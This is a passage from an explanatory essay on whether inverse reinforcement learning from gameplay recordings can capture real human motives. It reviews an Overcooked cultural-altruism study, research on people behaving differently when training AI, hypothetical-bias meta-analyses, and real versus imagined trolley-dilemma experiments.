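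The Latino-trained agent donated more often. Agents also tended to donate more when they were rich and when the other agent's balance was low. These results held when the researchers changed the episode length and the odds of a large expense.

This is a transfer of altruism only if the learned weight measures concern for the other chef, which is doubtful. Each recording ends when the player puts the onion down, before the other chef can pick up a shared onion. If the other chef is holding an onion during a recording, it must have fetched that onion itself or been given it earlier. An onion on the bridge would be a more direct sign of sharing, but the money task has no bridge.

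The correspondences are also open to question. An onion in the pot is a third of a soup and will be worth points within seconds, whereas money in hand protects against going broke. The researchers' list of features included "agent has onion", which looks closer to "I have the resource" than "onions in pot" does. Both money features are also yes-or-no, so an agent with 50 units gets the same reward for its wealth as an agent with 1 unit.

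Another issue is the exchange rate between onions and money. Suppose the other agent is about to run out of money, and one donated unit would keep it going for one more step. Giving that unit earns the donor a reward of *w*, which is 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent. It also creates a probability *p* that the donor will be broke for one step later on. Being broke lowers the donor's reward by 2, because it loses the reward of 1 for having money and incurs a penalty of 1. The donor therefore gives if *w* is greater than 2*p*, so the White-trained agent accepts a risk of up to 4% and the Latino-trained agent a risk of up to 13.5%.

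This assumes that having money matters as much as having onions. If it matters *k* times as much, both learned weights grow by a factor of *k*, while the penalty, which was not learned from the cooking game, stays at 1. The agent then donates if *kw* is greater than *p*(*k* + 1).

| *k* | Highest risk the White-trained agent accepts | Highest risk the Latino-trained agent accepts | Who donates at a risk of 5% |
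|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.5% | Neither |
| 1 | 4% | 13.5% | Only the Latino-trained agent |
| 10 | 7.3% | 24.5% | Both |

The recordings give no reason to prefer one row over another, because no player handled money or could go broke. Recording more games of *Overcooked* wouldn't change that. The agents' level of generosity in the money task therefore comes largely from a choice the researchers made themselves.

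The finding that the Latino-trained agent is more generous is safer, but uninteresting because the cooking game's results almost guaranteed it. The agents differ only in *w*, which was 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent and 0.08 for the other. If everything else is the same, a larger *w* can't make a reward-maximising agent keep the other player in funds for less of the time.

Having people play keep or donate would show whether the motive had transferred, but nobody ran that test. Oliveira and colleagues leave it to future research, adding that if people's choices didn't match the agents', the AI would be "culturally misaligned". They also cite a reason to expect mismatches. Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. Features that record only who has the resource would not capture that difference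 in presentation.

Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's account of the work that a company could use this approach to fine-tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. The experiment is far from supporting that. Players' backgrounds explained little of the variation in sharing, so even if the group averages were right, they would be a poor guide to any one user.

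### What inferring a reward adds to copying

Still, the researchers have a good argument for IRL over plain imitation. A system that copied the Latino players might reproduce their average sharing in the original kitchen just as well, but it would have nothing to apply to a decision about donating. IRL learns a weight on "the other has the resource", which could at least be carried over to that decision. In the six new kitchens, the features kept their meaning, so nobody had to reinterpret the weights.

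People can also inspect the weights. Oliveira and colleagues propose that users and administrators check them periodically as a system goes on learning, which is much harder with a neural network of billions of parameters. The keep-or-donate example shows why this is useful, since the objections above are possible only because anyone can see the 0.27, the 1 and the penalty.

The method needs a set of features that mean the same to people in both settings, and so far a human has to supply it. The researchers hope that future systems will learn such features from many tasks. They warn that hand-made features can introduce bias and that learned ones may be hard to interpret, which would reduce the method's advantage over copying.

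### Players who know they are training a machine

Players may also behave differently because they know a machine will learn from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes a split of a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, even though they would earn more by accepting.

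In the first experiment, participants answered 24 proposals for splitting $10, with offers ranging from $1 to $6. Half the proposals supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. The 103 people in the control group were told nothing about training. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $3 or less, but treated fair offers about the same as the control group.

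These participants may have wanted a more generous opponent next time. So in a second experiment, with about 335 people, the researchers told one group that only other participants would face the AI. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group did, and about as many as people who expected to face the AI themselves. But rejecting an unfair offer cost them 15 cents at most, because the bonus was 5% of the payout from one randomly chosen round. Treiman and colleagues ask whether people would still reject unfair offers if more money were at stake.

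In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report the same pattern in five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The researchers also invited participants back and told them that their answers would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI earlier kept behaving differently, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit.

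The researchers are cautious about concluding that people want to teach machines to be fair. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that the participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), is consistent with his suggestion. Some participants trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. They rejected unfair offers even though accepting everything would have earned them payments immediately and produced an AI that would accept low offers later.

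An IRL method would wrongly attribute this shift to the player's preferences. Suppose a player normally accepts $2 out of $10 in 60% of cases, but in only 45% when training an AI. In the noisy-choice model, with *b* = 1 and values in dollars, the player's dislike of the unfair split is worth $1.60 normally and $2.20 during training. If no feature records that the player is teaching a machine, the method would take $2.20 as the player's actual preference. That estimate may better reflect how the player thinks a machine should behave, but it predicts the player's own choices less accurately.

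Knowing about the training may not be enough to cause the shift, though. In *Opting In?* (2026), Treiman, Ho and Kool let some participants choose whether their answers would train an AI and whether to read details about how. Most opted in, and most didn't read the details. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. But the readers chose to read, so they may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, detailed disclosures changed behaviour no more than brief ones did.

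So a consent form that players click through may barely change how they play, but a studio that hires demonstrators and explains what the recordings are for could see a noticeable difference. If a dataset mixes the two groups, a single reward function will describe neither well, so it would help to record which players knew what the recordings were for. Telling the hired players that a later session doesn't count towards training may not undo the difference, since returning participants in the 2024 study still played as if they were training the AI.

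## Experiments comparing imaginary and real money

Oliveira and colleagues thought that players of their cooking game might have shared differently if each soup had earned them money. Economists have tested the same idea in other tasks since the 1970s. They offer people the same choice with imaginary and with real consequences, ideally changing nothing but the stakes, and call the difference in people's choices hypothetical bias.

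### How to measure the gap

In most of these experiments, participants say how much they would pay for something. They never have to pay when the stakes are imaginary, but they may when the stakes are real, so anyone hoping for a bargain will be tempted to name a low price. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a common solution, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery. The participant names the highest price they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the named one, the participant has to buy at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no sale. The named price affects whether the participant buys but not how much they pay, so their best strategy is to name the highest price they would really pay.

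Researchers then divide the average imaginary price by the average real one. A ratio of 1.5 means people overstated what they would pay by 50%.

The ratio is also evidence about whether people discount everything imaginary equally, which recordings of play don't settle. The most someone will pay for a good is the price at which the good and the money matter equally to them. If both matter half as much in an imaginary purchase, that price stays the same and the ratio is 1. A ratio of 1.35 implies that the imaginary good keeps 1.35 times as much of its importance as the imaginary money does.

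### Why the reviews give different ratios

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 ratios of hypothetical to actual value from 28 studies. The median was 1.35, but a few very large ratios raised the mean to 2.60. Without the largest ratio, 25.08, the mean would be 2.33.

Schmidt and Bijmolt found a smaller gap. Across 115 ratios from 77 studies of consumer goods and services, people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average, though in 16 cases they understated it. Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues (2019) found a larger gap in *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*. They reviewed 159 comparisons, and in the 84 that reported average prices under both kinds of stakes, the imaginary price was 3.2 times the real one on average. When they pooled the 54 comparisons that reported enough detail to weight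 each by its precision, the ratio fell to 1.79.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in calculation. Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which limits the influence of extreme values, and they excluded two outliers. In one of these, people said they would pay $109 for something that was actually worth $12 to them.

Schmidt and Bijmolt included only private goods, while the other two reviews also covered public goods such as nature conservation. Kanya and colleagues found an average ratio of 2.49 for purely private goods and 4.92 for purely public ones. In one study of rainforest protection, men asked a hypothetical question said they would give an average of $72.22, while men who faced a real request gave an average of $6.14. One plausible reason is that people feel generous when they promise money to protect a rainforest, even if they never have to pay it.

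Some of the measured gap may come from question format rather than stakes. In nearly a quarter of the comparisons that Kanya and colleagues reviewed, researchers used different formats for imaginary and real money, for example haggling over a price in one and offering a single take-it-or-leave-it price in the other. Murphy and colleagues excluded such mismatches, which helps explain their low median.

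Attempts to explain the rest have produced inconsistent results. Murphy and colleagues found that the ratio of hypothetical to real payments rises with the amount, from about 1 when people say they would pay $10 to 2 when they say $32.50. But their simplest equation gives a ratio of 1.84 at only $7.18, and they warn that the results depend heavily on the choice of model. They also found a larger bias among students and a smaller one when the same people answered both the hypothetical and the real-money question. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the opposite on both points.

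Even the direction of the bias varies. The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) quotes transport researchers who report that people usually value saving travel time substantially less in surveys than their real journeys imply. The player at the square also saves time by cutting across. An engineer therefore can't correct every weight learned from gameplay by dividing it by a single ratio from these reviews. Researchers can, however, reduce the bias in particular surveys, for example by asking people to swear to answer truthfully.

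### Choices that hardly change

People don't always choose differently when the stakes are real. *The effects of financial incentives in experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and reported that paying people, or paying them more, most often left average performance unchanged. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) re-examined the 36 studies in that review that compared imaginary stakes with real ones. In 26 of them, imaginary stakes shifted the average or typical value of at least one outcome. The two summaries are compatible, because a study that measured several outcomes counts among the 26 even if only one of them shifted. Both also combine different kinds of outcome. Camerer and Hogarth found that payment often improved performance in judgement tasks where effort helps, which concerns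 skill, and that it made people less generous and less inclined to take risks, which is closer to motive.

More recent experiments, several of which Fitzgerald summarises, found little or no average difference in some standard measures of preference. Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2021) gave people a list of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and people chose the safer one about equally often whether or not the money was real. They used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Most such studies only fail to find a difference, which is weaker evidence. In 2023, Brañas-Garza and colleagues found no significant difference in how much people discount money they would receive later. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2022) also found none when comparing average discount rates across many experiments.

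Gambling and waiting for money are simple choices about the chooser's own gains, and the results may not apply to many other kinds of choice. In the first part of their review, Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment on smokers by Green and Lawyer (2014). The smokers discounted delayed money equally whether the stakes were real or imaginary, but they discounted delayed cigarettes more steeply when they might really receive them.

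The real stakes in these experiments are also usually small. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* starts from Holt and Laury's 2002 results, which suggest that people's choices with imaginary or low payoffs don't predict well how they gamble for larger sums. Even if people behave the same way for imaginary money as for a few dollars, they might behave differently for a month's wages.

*Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) did test very high stakes, but it measured mistakes rather than preferences. One of its four tasks measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards an arbitrary number. Participants made a number from 0 to 100 using digits from their birth year and phone number. They then said whether, for example, the population of Uzbekistan in millions was above or below that number, and estimated the population. The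 other tasks were puzzles with tempting wrong answers, questions that people often get wrong because they ignore how common something is, and problems that require working out what would follow if something were true. Very high stakes made people take longer to answer but came nowhere near removing the errors.

If people make the same errors for points as for a large sum of money, a model of their errors built from gameplay may still work where the stakes are real. This is little evidence that their motives stay the same, though. Money doesn't enable people to solve a puzzle that is beyond their ability, but a player who runs over a bystander in a game can easily choose to brake for a real one.

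Real stakes may still change how consistently people choose. Fitzgerald cites a 1993 survey of 31 studies by Smith and Walker, in which real payment almost always brought choices closer to what theory predicted. In the noisy-choice model, this corresponds to a larger *b*. A player at the square with *s* = 0.25 and *w* = 2 would hit a real person in 12% of trials if *b* stayed at 2, but in about 2% if real stakes doubled *b*. An engineer who knew *s* and *w* exactly could therefore still overestimate the hit rate by a factor of six by assuming that *b* stayed at 2.

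### When averages agree but responses don't

Fitzgerald objects to what researchers infer from the null results. By June 2025, 46 articles had cited one or both of the papers by Brañas-Garza and colleagues on risk and time preferences, 15 of them to justify using data from purely imaginary stakes. He points out that most modern experiments measure how some change affects people's choices, and that equal average choices under real and imaginary stakes don't show that the change has the same effect under both.

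He separates two biases. Classical hypothetical bias is the average choice under imaginary stakes minus the average choice under real ones. Interactive hypothetical bias is the effect of some change under imaginary stakes minus its effect under real ones. Average choices are the same in play and in reality if classical bias is zero, and the change has the same effect in both if interactive bias is zero.

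His model makes the relation between them exact. Let *D* be 1 if the change is present and 0 if it isn't, and let *S* be 1 if the stakes are imaginary and 0 if they are real. The average choice is then

*Y* = α + β₁*D* + β₂*S* + β₃*DS*.

The effect of the change is β₁ under real stakes and β₁ + β₃ under imaginary ones, so interactive bias is β₃. Classical bias is β₂ + *p*β₃, where *p* is the share of cases in which the change is present. Classical bias is therefore zero whenever β₂ = −*p*β₃, even if β₃ is large.

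Suppose drivers in a game brake half the time, whether or not a person is in the road, but in reality the same drivers brake 20% of the time when the road is clear and 80% when someone is in it.

| | Road clear | Person in the road | Average if someone is there half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reality | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The averages are equal, so classical bias is zero. But a person in the road raises braking by 60 percentage points in reality and does not change it in play, so interactive bias is −60 points. In the formula, β₂ is 30 and *p*β₃ is half of −60, or −30, so the two sum to zero.

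A machine that copied how people brake in the game would brake as often as real drivers but often at the wrong times, so an engineer who checked only how often people brake would miss the problem. In 100 encounters, 50 of them with a person in the road, the machine would fail to brake for 25 people, while real drivers would fail to brake for 10. IRL wouldn't fix this, because with *b* = 1 the noisy-choice model gives a person in the road a weight of zero when fitted to play and about 2.8 when fitted to real driving.

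The averages also match only because of how often people happen to be in the road. If someone is there in only 1 of 100 encounters, real drivers brake 20.6% of the time on average, while drivers in the game still brake 50% of the time. The mix of circumstances a machine operates in keeps changing, so it has to respond correctly to each circumstance, and a matching average doesn't show that it will.

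Fitzgerald found that the two biases had opposite signs when he re-analysed an experiment by Ceccato and colleagues (2018). In the experiment, 348 people each used two envelopes to divide five euros between themselves and a stranger. The money started in their own envelope for some and in the stranger's for others. People left the stranger 9.3 percentage points more of the money when it was imaginary than when it was real. This is classical bias, and it makes people look more generous than they are. The effect of starting with the money in one's own envelope was 9.5 points lower with imaginary money than with real money, which is interactive bias.

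The standard error is about 2.6 points for the first estimate and about 5.2 for the second, so the true value of the second could be zero. Estimating interactive bias requires comparing two differences rather than two averages, which doubles the standard error when the four groups are the same size. A researcher would need four times as many participants to measure it as precisely as classical bias, which helps explain why good evidence on it is scarce. Fitzgerald looked for experiments that varied both the stakes and something else and whose data had been published, and he re-analysed only three.

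Research on vaccination by Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2024), which Fitzgerald also cites, provides a clearer case. People who said they were keener to get vaccinated were more likely to do it. But an incentive based on donations lowered people's stated willingness to get vaccinated while raising actual vaccinations, so anyone who relied on the stated answers would have dropped an incentive that worked.

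Reversals like this may be unusual. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compares five field studies of nudges, small changes meant to steer behaviour, with imaginary versions of the same situations. The researchers wrote four styles of scenario for each field study, and their dataset, *Nudging Hypotheticals (2024)* (2025), covers 20 experiments with 16,114 participants. The imaginary versions tended to predict the direction of an effect correctly, but their estimates of its size were unreliable. That meets the weaker standard that Kessler and Vesterlund defend for laboratory experiments.

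Fitzgerald's argument also applies to differences between groups. He cites a study that found doctors less averse to financial risk than students when the money was imaginary. Even if imaginary stakes leave the overall average unchanged, they could affect doctors and students differently and so widen, shrink or reverse the gap. Similarly, paying for each soup in the cooking game could change the gap in sharing between Latino and White players without changing average sharing.

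### How real is the "real" side?

Many experiments in this field compare an imaginary choice with a slightly more realistic one. Haghani and colleagues therefore sort the data into five degrees of realism, which they illustrate with drivers choosing between routes. They also count how many studies of choice experiments used each degree as the realistic benchmark.

| Degree | Kind of data | Example | Studies using it as the benchmark |
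|---|---|---|---|
| I | Choices without consequences | An online survey about routes | None |
| II | Choices with some real consequences | A driving simulator where people sit through the delays and pay real tolls | 39 |
| III | Set tasks in a real setting | Instructions to make particular trips in one's own car | 7 |
| IV | Everyday choices that people report or know someone is recording | Routes drawn on a map, or a GPS device in the car | 16 |
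| V | Everyday choices that researchers observe without influencing them | Location data from mobile phone companies | 7 |

Only seven studies, all in transport and consumer economics, compared imaginary choices with what people do when no researcher is influencing them. More than five times as many used degree II. Much of what economists know about hypothetical bias therefore concerns the difference between choosing for no money and choosing for a little money, among people who know they are in a study.

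Ordinary gameplay, including the cooking game, is at degree I for money and harm. The players who trained an AI in the ultimatum game were at degree II because their answers could change their bonus by a few cents. Anyone playing for a tournament prize is also at degree II. Recordings that people make at home for fun may be degree V evidence of how people play, but that doesn't make them better evidence of how the same people drive.

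For time, even ordinary gameplay is closer to degree II. A player who cuts across the square saves ten real seconds, while the injury is imaginary. In a survey, both would be imaginary, and the two discounts could partly cancel, as they do when imaginary money buys an imaginary good. In a game, the player may feel the delay fully and the injury hardly at all. A recording of that choice could therefore be a less accurate measure of the trade-off between time and harm than a survey would be.

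More vivid graphics don't obviously solve this. Fitzgerald also re-analysed an experiment by Fang and colleagues (2021) in which people chose whether to buy yoghurt using pictures, labels or a virtual reality supermarket. Only some of them really had to pay. Across the conditions, people were 18 percentage points more likely to buy when they didn't have to pay. The virtual supermarket's estimated effect on that gap was too noisy to distinguish from zero.

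Every study that Haghani and colleagues counted used degree I for the imaginary side of its comparison. None tested whether people's choices in a simulator with real tolls match their choices on the road. A studio that paid its players for careful driving would therefore have little evidence on whether the payment had made their recordings realistic enough.

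## Experiments comparing described and real harm to others

Most experiments on imaginary money concern what people would give up for something they want themselves, but the player who cuts across the square trades a gain against harm to someone else. Psychologists have mostly studied such choices by describing them on paper, often as sacrificial dilemmas, in which a person must either let several people be harmed or harm fewer to prevent it. The standard example is the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem from 1967, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and pulling a lever would divert it towards one person on another track. Pulling the lever is called the utilitarian choice because it harms the fewest people. Psychologists usually call refusing "deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong even if they reduce the total harm.

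Researchers can't ethically stage this dilemma with real deaths, so they have substituted electric shocks, lost meals and lost bonuses. A few have compared people's answers to a described dilemma with what they, or similar people, did when they believed the harm was real.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) gave each participant £20 and 20 chances to spend up to £1 of it on protecting a stranger from an electric shock. Paying the full pound cancelled the shock, paying nothing meant the stranger received the strongest one, and amounts in between weakened it. At the end, participants pressed a button that multiplied their remaining money by a random number from 1 to 10, so they could receive up to £200. If all multipliers were equally likely, each pound spent on the stranger cost the participant £5.50 on average.

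The researchers worked hard to make this believable. Participants met the stranger, who was secretly working for the researchers, and received a mild shock themselves, which they rated 3.25 out of 10 for pain on average. They then watched the stranger's hand react to each shock on what they thought was a live video link, but the videos were recordings of earlier shocks.

The 20 people who did this in the laboratory kept an average of £12.52. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the situation, said they would keep an average of £1.53. Everyone in the laboratory kept some of the money, but only 7% of the readers said they would. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74% predicted the opposite, that people would keep less money when the shocks were real.

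Both groups were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of £11. A bigger problem is that the two groups did different tasks. The readers answered a single question about whether they would spend their £20 to prevent the shocks or keep it at the other person's expense. The people in the laboratory made 20 decisions and could pay a little each time, which makes it easier to compromise.

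FeldmanHall and colleagues' second study shows how much the presentation of an imaginary task affects people's choices. They tested three more imaginary versions, each on different people. In one, 63 people read a longer description. In another, 18 people played all 20 rounds on a computer. In the "near-real" version, 15 people also met the stranger and felt the sample shock before playing the rounds. People kept more money as the versions became more detailed, and in the near-real version they kept about as much as people with real money and apparently real shocks. The near-real version differed from the real one only in that the money and shocks were imaginary and a blue screen replaced the video.

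So stakes alone can't explain the £11 gap, because it disappeared when the researchers kept the task nearly the same. They could still have missed a smaller effect. If choices varied as much in the near-real group as in the real one, they could easily have missed a true difference of about £3 in either direction.

The near-real result is encouraging for anyone who records gameplay, since that version was in effect a game with an imaginary victim. FeldmanHall and colleagues think rich detail leaves people less to imagine, which brings their choices closer to real ones. But participants who know that nobody is getting hurt, and who see a bank balance on the screen every round, may simply try to finish with a high score. The averages would then match by coincidence and could differ if the shocks were stronger or the payout smaller. The researchers varied neither, so they didn't test whether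 real and near-real choices would change in the same way. An ordinary video game also resembles the computer version more, since players don't meet the victim, and people kept significantly less money in the computer version than in the near-real one.

### One mouse or five

In the shock task, the participant profits from the harm, but Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a dilemma without any profit. Students first completed an online questionnaire, rating from 1 to 5 how appropriate the utilitarian option was in each of ten sacrificial dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory, one at a time, and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told the student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed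 a button to send it to the single mouse. The timer started at once. When it ran out, the machine delivered no shock, and another experimenter explained the deception.

The researchers used mice because human victims would have had to consent, and people who volunteer for a shock differ from the unwilling person on the track. For comparison, 83 other students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a paragraph describing the laboratory and said whether they would press the button.

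Of the people who read about the dilemma, 34% said they would let the five mice be shocked, compared with 16% who did so in the laboratory. Real stakes seemed to make people more utilitarian, but the comparison again mixes stakes with format, because the laboratory had cages and a running clock while the readers had only a written description.

Bostyn and colleagues used the questionnaire to test whether the students who most favoured utilitarian options on paper were also the most likely to press a real button. They measured this with an odds ratio, which is 1 when ratings and choices are unrelated. The ratio was 2.14 for the imaginary mice, which was statistically significant, and 1.35 for the real ones, which was not. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Empathy, enjoyment of hard thinking and psychopathic traits all correlated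 with the students' ratings on paper, but none predicted what they did with the real mice.

Although the ratings didn't clearly predict what students chose in the real situation, they did predict how students felt about the choice. Students who favoured utilitarian options in the hypothetical dilemmas had fewer doubts and less discomfort about their decision, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

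How real the shock seemed to the students is uncertain. During the debriefing, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, though only 12 had been completely sure. Hindsight may have raised these figures, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. Still, for the average student, the "real" harm in this experiment was something like an even chance of a painful shock. In the noisy-choice model, that student's *s*, which measures how real the harm seems, may have been closer to a half than to 1.

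### The dispute over the mice

The mouse experiment drew four published commentaries in 2019. Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that Bostyn and colleagues had never tested whether 2.14 and 1.35 differ. A significant result and a non-significant one can easily come from equally strong relations. When Evans and Brandt combined the two samples, the difference was well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.32). Their Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data, favoured "no difference" by 3.47 to 1. But they estimated that the experiment had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so it couldn't establish whether one exists.

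In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted the test and blamed the sample size. They calculated another Bayes factor, which made a weaker relation for real mice about 1.5 times as credible as no difference, and granted that neither factor was strong evidence. They also argued that their sample for the real mice had a 97% chance of detecting a relation as strong as 2.14. Their own results suggest that the chance was only a little better than even, because the figures for the real mice imply a wide 95% confidence interval, about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both 1 and 2.14.

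Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to the scoring. Students had rated both options in every dilemma, and Bostyn and colleagues had entered the two ratings into their analysis separately. Since the real choice was between the two options, Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. This raised the odds ratio for the real mice to 1.56 (*p* = 0.077, or 0.038 in a one-sided test for a positive relation), and the Bayes factor favoured neither hypothesis. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtraction treats a student who approves of both options like one who approves of neither, and that it wrongly assumes the two ratings vary equally. They added that a small effect would hardly change their conclusion. The most likely reading seems to be that there is a small positive relation, which a sample of 192 students was too small to establish. Later experiments support this reading.

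Colman, Gold and Pulford also disputed the direction of the effect. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, they described their earlier experiment, which had the opposite result. Participants could click a switch to make one child in a Ugandan orphanage lose a meal instead of five others. Among British participants, 91% said they would click, but only 80% did so when the meals were real. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%. Bostyn and Roets answered that the children would not have had these meals without the experiment, so participants were distributing a benefit rather than inflicting pain. The children were also on another continent and would miss the meals weeks later, while the mice were in the room.

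Colman and colleagues also doubted that the students had believed the shocks were real, because Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, which used fake shocks, are well known. Bostyn and Roets replied that whether people believe in a shock depends on how the set-up looks when they choose, and that delivering real shocks afterwards would have made no difference. They had also asked the students about their suspicions, which researchers who avoid deception often don't do.

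Finally, Plunkett and Greene questioned whether dilemmas should predict individual behaviour. Most people approve of pulling the lever but disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and Plunkett and Greene value this contrast for what it reveals about processes that everyone shares. They compared demanding predictions about individuals to faulting an optical illusion for not measuring eyesight. According to Bostyn and Roets, another commentary accepted their findings but argued that hypothetical dilemmas help explain how people judge each other's decisions. Bostyn and Roets defended the study of differences between people, but they agreed that dilemmas can be valuable even if they don't predict real behaviour. But an engineer who wants to learn motives from play does so in order to predict real behaviour.

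### Shocks to people

In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. Across two studies, 794 participants faced three people with electrodes on their wrists, all working with the researchers. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to shock the third instead. According to Bostyn in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, participants could walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

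Two weeks earlier, participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas, including the trolley problem and one about a general deciding whether to bomb a terrorist hideout next to a kindergarten. The researchers report that these answers "moderately predict" the real choices, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions imply that the hypothetical and real choices ranked participants somewhat similarly, in a sample about four times as large as the one that faced the real-mouse dilemma. Because the hypothetical dilemmas differed from the laboratory one, the answers provide no evidence on whether imaginary and real shocks lead to the same average choice.

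In one study the researchers also varied how close participants had to get to the people they might shock, and in the other they varied those people's gender. Neither had a significant effect on participants' choices.

After watching the shocks, every participant faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain fairly. In an earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) put the figure at 35% of 438 participants. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about the second. This is compatible with two thirds of people choosing the same way twice. If 79% of people chose one option each time and the two choices were unrelated, about a third would still switch.

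Even a real choice, then, didn't predict another real choice that the same person made shortly afterwards, so it would be unreasonable to expect an imaginary choice to do much better. An engineer who tests a motive inferred from gameplay against one real decision may find poor agreement even if the motive is correct, because a single decision depends on many other things.

The participants' reasons suggest what else their choices depend on. Some counted the people harmed, and some refused on principle to hurt anyone. Others thought pain was easier to bear in company, so the person sitting alone deserved protection. Some didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and preferred to leave it to fate. One participant who had switched explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

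An IRL method whose only feature was the number of people shocked would have to treat most of this as noise. It would need another feature for who had already suffered, much as the agents in the cooking game would have needed one for whether the other chef had helped them. Features for the past are easy to add once someone has thought of them, but it is harder to know in advance that people will care whether a victim suffers alone.

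### Answers from four to five years earlier

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), Dickinson made the harm financial. He recruited 301 people who had answered six trolley dilemmas about imaginary deaths four to five years earlier. Each received a fixed $2 payment and started with a $1 bonus. They then chose whether to pull a lever to divert a trolley from the main track to a side track. Each bag on the tracks stood for another participant's bonus, and the trolley destroyed the bags on whichever track it took. There were 15 versions, with zero, one, three or five bags on each track. A random draw decided whose choice would take effect and in which version, and the decision-maker's own bonus was always safe.

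Dickinson classed people as utilitarian if they destroyed the fewest bonuses in every version where the numbers differed. People whose old answers were utilitarian in the same sense were 13 percentage points more likely to be classed as utilitarian with bonuses, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. People who had once failed to pull the lever when that would have saved more lives were 18 points more likely to make the same kind of choice with bonuses, but the evidence was weaker (*p* about 0.07). These estimates control for age, sex, sleepiness, general generosity and scores on a test of careful thinking.

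Many of the 15 versions were not really dilemmas. If five bonuses lie on the main track and none on the side track, pulling the lever hurts nobody, and someone who leaves it alone may not be paying attention. When Dickinson counted only versions with bags on both tracks, the advantage of people whose old answers were utilitarian fell to 7 points, which chance could explain. This was a weak test, though, because only one of the six old dilemmas had unequal numbers of people on both tracks, and a single answer from years ago is a poor measure of anyone's morals.

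Part of the consistency over the years may therefore reflect skill rather than motive. People were about 3 points more likely to be fully utilitarian for each extra question they got right on the six-question test of careful thinking. Old answers still predicted new ones among people with equal scores, but a short test can't capture every difference in how carefully people read instructions.

Personality measures were less useful. In an earlier study of these participants, people with "light" traits, such as faith in humanity, had made more utilitarian choices about imaginary deaths. Dickinson found no such link when real bonuses were at stake. In the mouse experiment, traits that correlated with students' hypothetical answers also failed to predict their real choices. So a trait that explains how people behave in a game may not explain how they behave outside it.

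### A shock, a dollar and a life

Even the real stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with a death. A shock ends quickly and does no lasting damage, and Dickinson acknowledges that his stakes were low. A participant who destroyed five bonuses to save one cost strangers a net $4 at most, and usually nothing, because the draw picked someone else's choice. A delivery robot that injures a pedestrian does far more harm than any of these participants could. Extending the results to that case requires assuming that people treat a death as a larger version of a shock, which none of these experiments tested.

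In one experiment, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022, *Ends versus Means*) put real lives at stake indirectly, through donations to a charity that treats tuberculosis in India. A donation of €380 pays for treating five patients, which saves one life on average. In a trolley dilemma built from these donations, saving three people meant actively giving up the treatment that would save one other. About 25% of participants refused, the same share as when the lives were imaginary.

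Here the levels agreed at stakes far higher than a shock. But the participants never met a patient, and nobody could tell them which person would die. In the mouse experiment, participants could see the victim, but the harm was small. Researchers cannot ethically combine a visible victim with a risk of death, so no experiment shows how people choose when someone in front of them may really die, which is the situation a driver faces at a crossing.

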